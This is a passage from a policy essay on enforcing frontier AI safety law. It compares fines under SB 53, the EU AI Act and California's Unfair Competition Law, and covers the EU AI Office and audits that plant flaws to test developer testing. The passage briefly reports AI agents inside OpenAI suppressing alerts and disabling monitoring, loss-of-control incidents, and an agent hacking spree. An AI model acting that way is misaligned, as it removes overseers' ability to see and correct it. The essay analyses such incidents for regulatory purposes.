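| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million in a single decision |
| Unfair Competition Law, California | $2,500 per violation | $10,000, if the court counts only four |

If the chance of a penalty is 14.4%, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $144,000 per violation. Rinehart's highest estimate for the first year of paperwork under New York's bill was about $283,000. A company that skipped the paperwork would save money if this counted as one violation. If it counted as two, the expected penalty would be $288,000, and complying would be slightly cheaper. SB 53's fines may therefore be large enough to get companies to write and publish documents.

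The penalties are far too small to make expensive safety work worthwhile for a company. Suppose extra tests delay a model by two weeks, and each day of delay costs the company $5 million in profit. Skipping the tests would save $70 million. At the same odds of having to pay, the state would need to be able to prove 487 violations before the tests became the cheaper option. Even if the company were certain to pay, it would take more than 70 violations.

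Europe's maximum fine could deter the company in this example, since 14.4% of $600 million is $86.4 million. But it would not deter Alder, the imaginary developer that gains $1 billion by skipping its safety work, unless Alder had more than $33 billion in revenue and was certain to pay the full amount. Regulators seldom impose the maximum for a first offence.

The Unfair Competition Law has the smallest penalty per violation, but a court decides what counts as one violation. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication separately under this law and a similar one on advertising, at $1,250 each. If a court counted OpenAI's statements about safety in the same way, the total could be many times any penalty available under SB 53.

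Fines are also only part of what a company loses. A lawsuit takes up managers' time, can expose internal documents, and may frighten customers. An order to stop testing until the safeguards improve could cost a developer more than any of the American fines. Defenders of SB 53 can reasonably say that these pressures make its low penalties less important. But the pressures are strongest when an official brings a case, so they also depend on p. The state needs investigators to raise p, and raising it from 14.4% to 50% would deter companies as much as making every fine three and a half times larger.

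### Europe's AI Office

The European Union has given that job to a dedicated body, the AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. If the office became worried that Heron, the purchasing model from the earlier example, could cause a shortage of medicines, it could start by demanding the developer's records. The developer would risk a fine for incomplete or misleading answers.

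If the records were not enough, the Office could evaluate Heron itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It could ask for access through the model's normal interface or for further access, such as to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a systemic risk. If the evaluation gave serious grounds for concern, the Commission could ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer might offer to limit the size of Heron's orders, and the Commission could then make that offer legally binding without a new law.

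The power to withdraw a model may worry developers more than the fines. If a company earns a quarter of its total revenue from selling one model in Europe, three months off the market there would cost it 6.25% of its annual revenue, more than double the maximum fine.

The Office is small for this work. In 2025, the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff in six units, some of whom worked on research or on promoting the use of AI. Each of the largest developers can assign far more people than that to a single model.

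No fine, recall or forced withdrawal seems to have become public in the first four months. This is weak evidence about whether the system works, because European competition cases often take years and the Office may have obtained documents or changes without announcing them. The companies would know, but the public cannot yet tell whether the Office has acted privately or not at all.

The Office enforces the Act largely through the Code of Practice, which Martino Lena thinks a developer can satisfy while disclosing little. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. Such a team could see an alarm the day it went off, without having to know in advance which document to request. But it might become too friendly with the people it supervised, so the Office would be wise to rotate its members.

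In Britain, testers have to rely on a company's permission. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having embedded outside evaluators. Both decisions may have been sensible, but Anthropic was free to decide otherwise. In the EU, a developer that refused the AI Office access to a model could be fined.

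### Why vague promises are safer

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why a cautious company might prefer a vague framework under SB 53. If OpenAI had written that every model rated "high" for cybersecurity must have the extra safeguards, whatever its other abilities, the Midas Project would have had an easy case, but the ambiguous wording gave OpenAI a defence. OpenAI adopted the framework before SB 53 became law, and there is no evidence that it wrote the passage unclearly on purpose, but other companies' lawyers will have noticed that the ambiguity was useful.

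Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thinks companies have little excuse for violating the law, because it lets them choose their own safety plan and change it as needed. He told Nolan that this made the alleged violation "especially embarrassing". He is right that the law requires little, but a company can therefore avoid the same embarrassment in future by promising less in its plan.

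Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a company that wrote nothing useful about one of the ten required subjects might already be breaking the law. That requirement probably prevents empty frameworks, but it does much less to prevent a sentence such as "we consider a range of relevant evidence", which covers the subject honestly but commits the company to almost nothing.

Minimum requirements set by a government, as in the FRONTIER Act, would be a better remedy. For unforeseen harms, the requirements would have to be about procedure. For instance, developers might have to specify in every framework who can pause a test when agents do something nobody can explain, and how quickly that person must decide.

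Legislators could also tell courts to interpret an ambiguous promise against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. That would have weakened OpenAI's position in February. Fining a company that honestly misunderstood its own document would be harsh, so developers would need a way to ask the state first whether their framework requires a certain safeguard, and to get an answer within, say, ten days. American taxpayers can already ask the Internal Revenue Service how it will treat a transaction before they make it. Under such a system, OpenAI could have asked before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the state would have had to take a position.

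### Evidence inside the company

A regulator also needs facts that the company may not want to hand over. California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). When he sued seven weeks later, he accused the company of obstructing the investigation. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state claims to have received only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office to share information.

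No court has decided who is right. OpenAI did give the state its count of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents. But the state says it could not get a full list of them before it sued, despite being a large government with subpoena powers.

A company in this position has little reason to volunteer more information. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Competitors that find a similar problem may now hesitate to disclose it.

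The lawsuit should help with this, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and penalise it for refusing. A law could also make hiding an incident cost a company more than reporting it. SB 53 currently sets the same maximum penalty, $1 million, for failing to report an incident as for breaking a promise in a framework. If the maximum for hiding an incident were $50 million, a company with a one in ten chance of being exposed would face an expected penalty of up to $5 million. That would outweigh the bad publicity from many small incidents, though not from a disaster.

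Even a regulator with access to every document would struggle to prove that a developer had not searched hard enough for dangers that nobody has found. After an attack, the regulator can point to the warnings that staff missed. But if no attack has happened yet, the developer can produce a list of several hundred tests, and the regulator cannot name the danger that a better test would have revealed, because any danger it could name would no longer be unforeseen.

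An inspector could get round this by using Kolt's idea of planted flaws to test how well a developer's own testers search. Suppose the inspector plants 20 faults in a copy of a model and the testers find 8, or 40%. If the same testers have found 12 real faults by the same methods, the model probably has about 30 real faults (12 ÷ 0.4), 18 of them undiscovered. This assumes that the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones. The regulator would then have good evidence that the search was inadequate, even though it couldn't name any of the 18 undiscovered faults.

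The method would expose careless or hurried testing, and developers would find it hard to satisfy with paperwork. But inspectors can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, so even testers who found all 20 might not recognise a new kind of danger.
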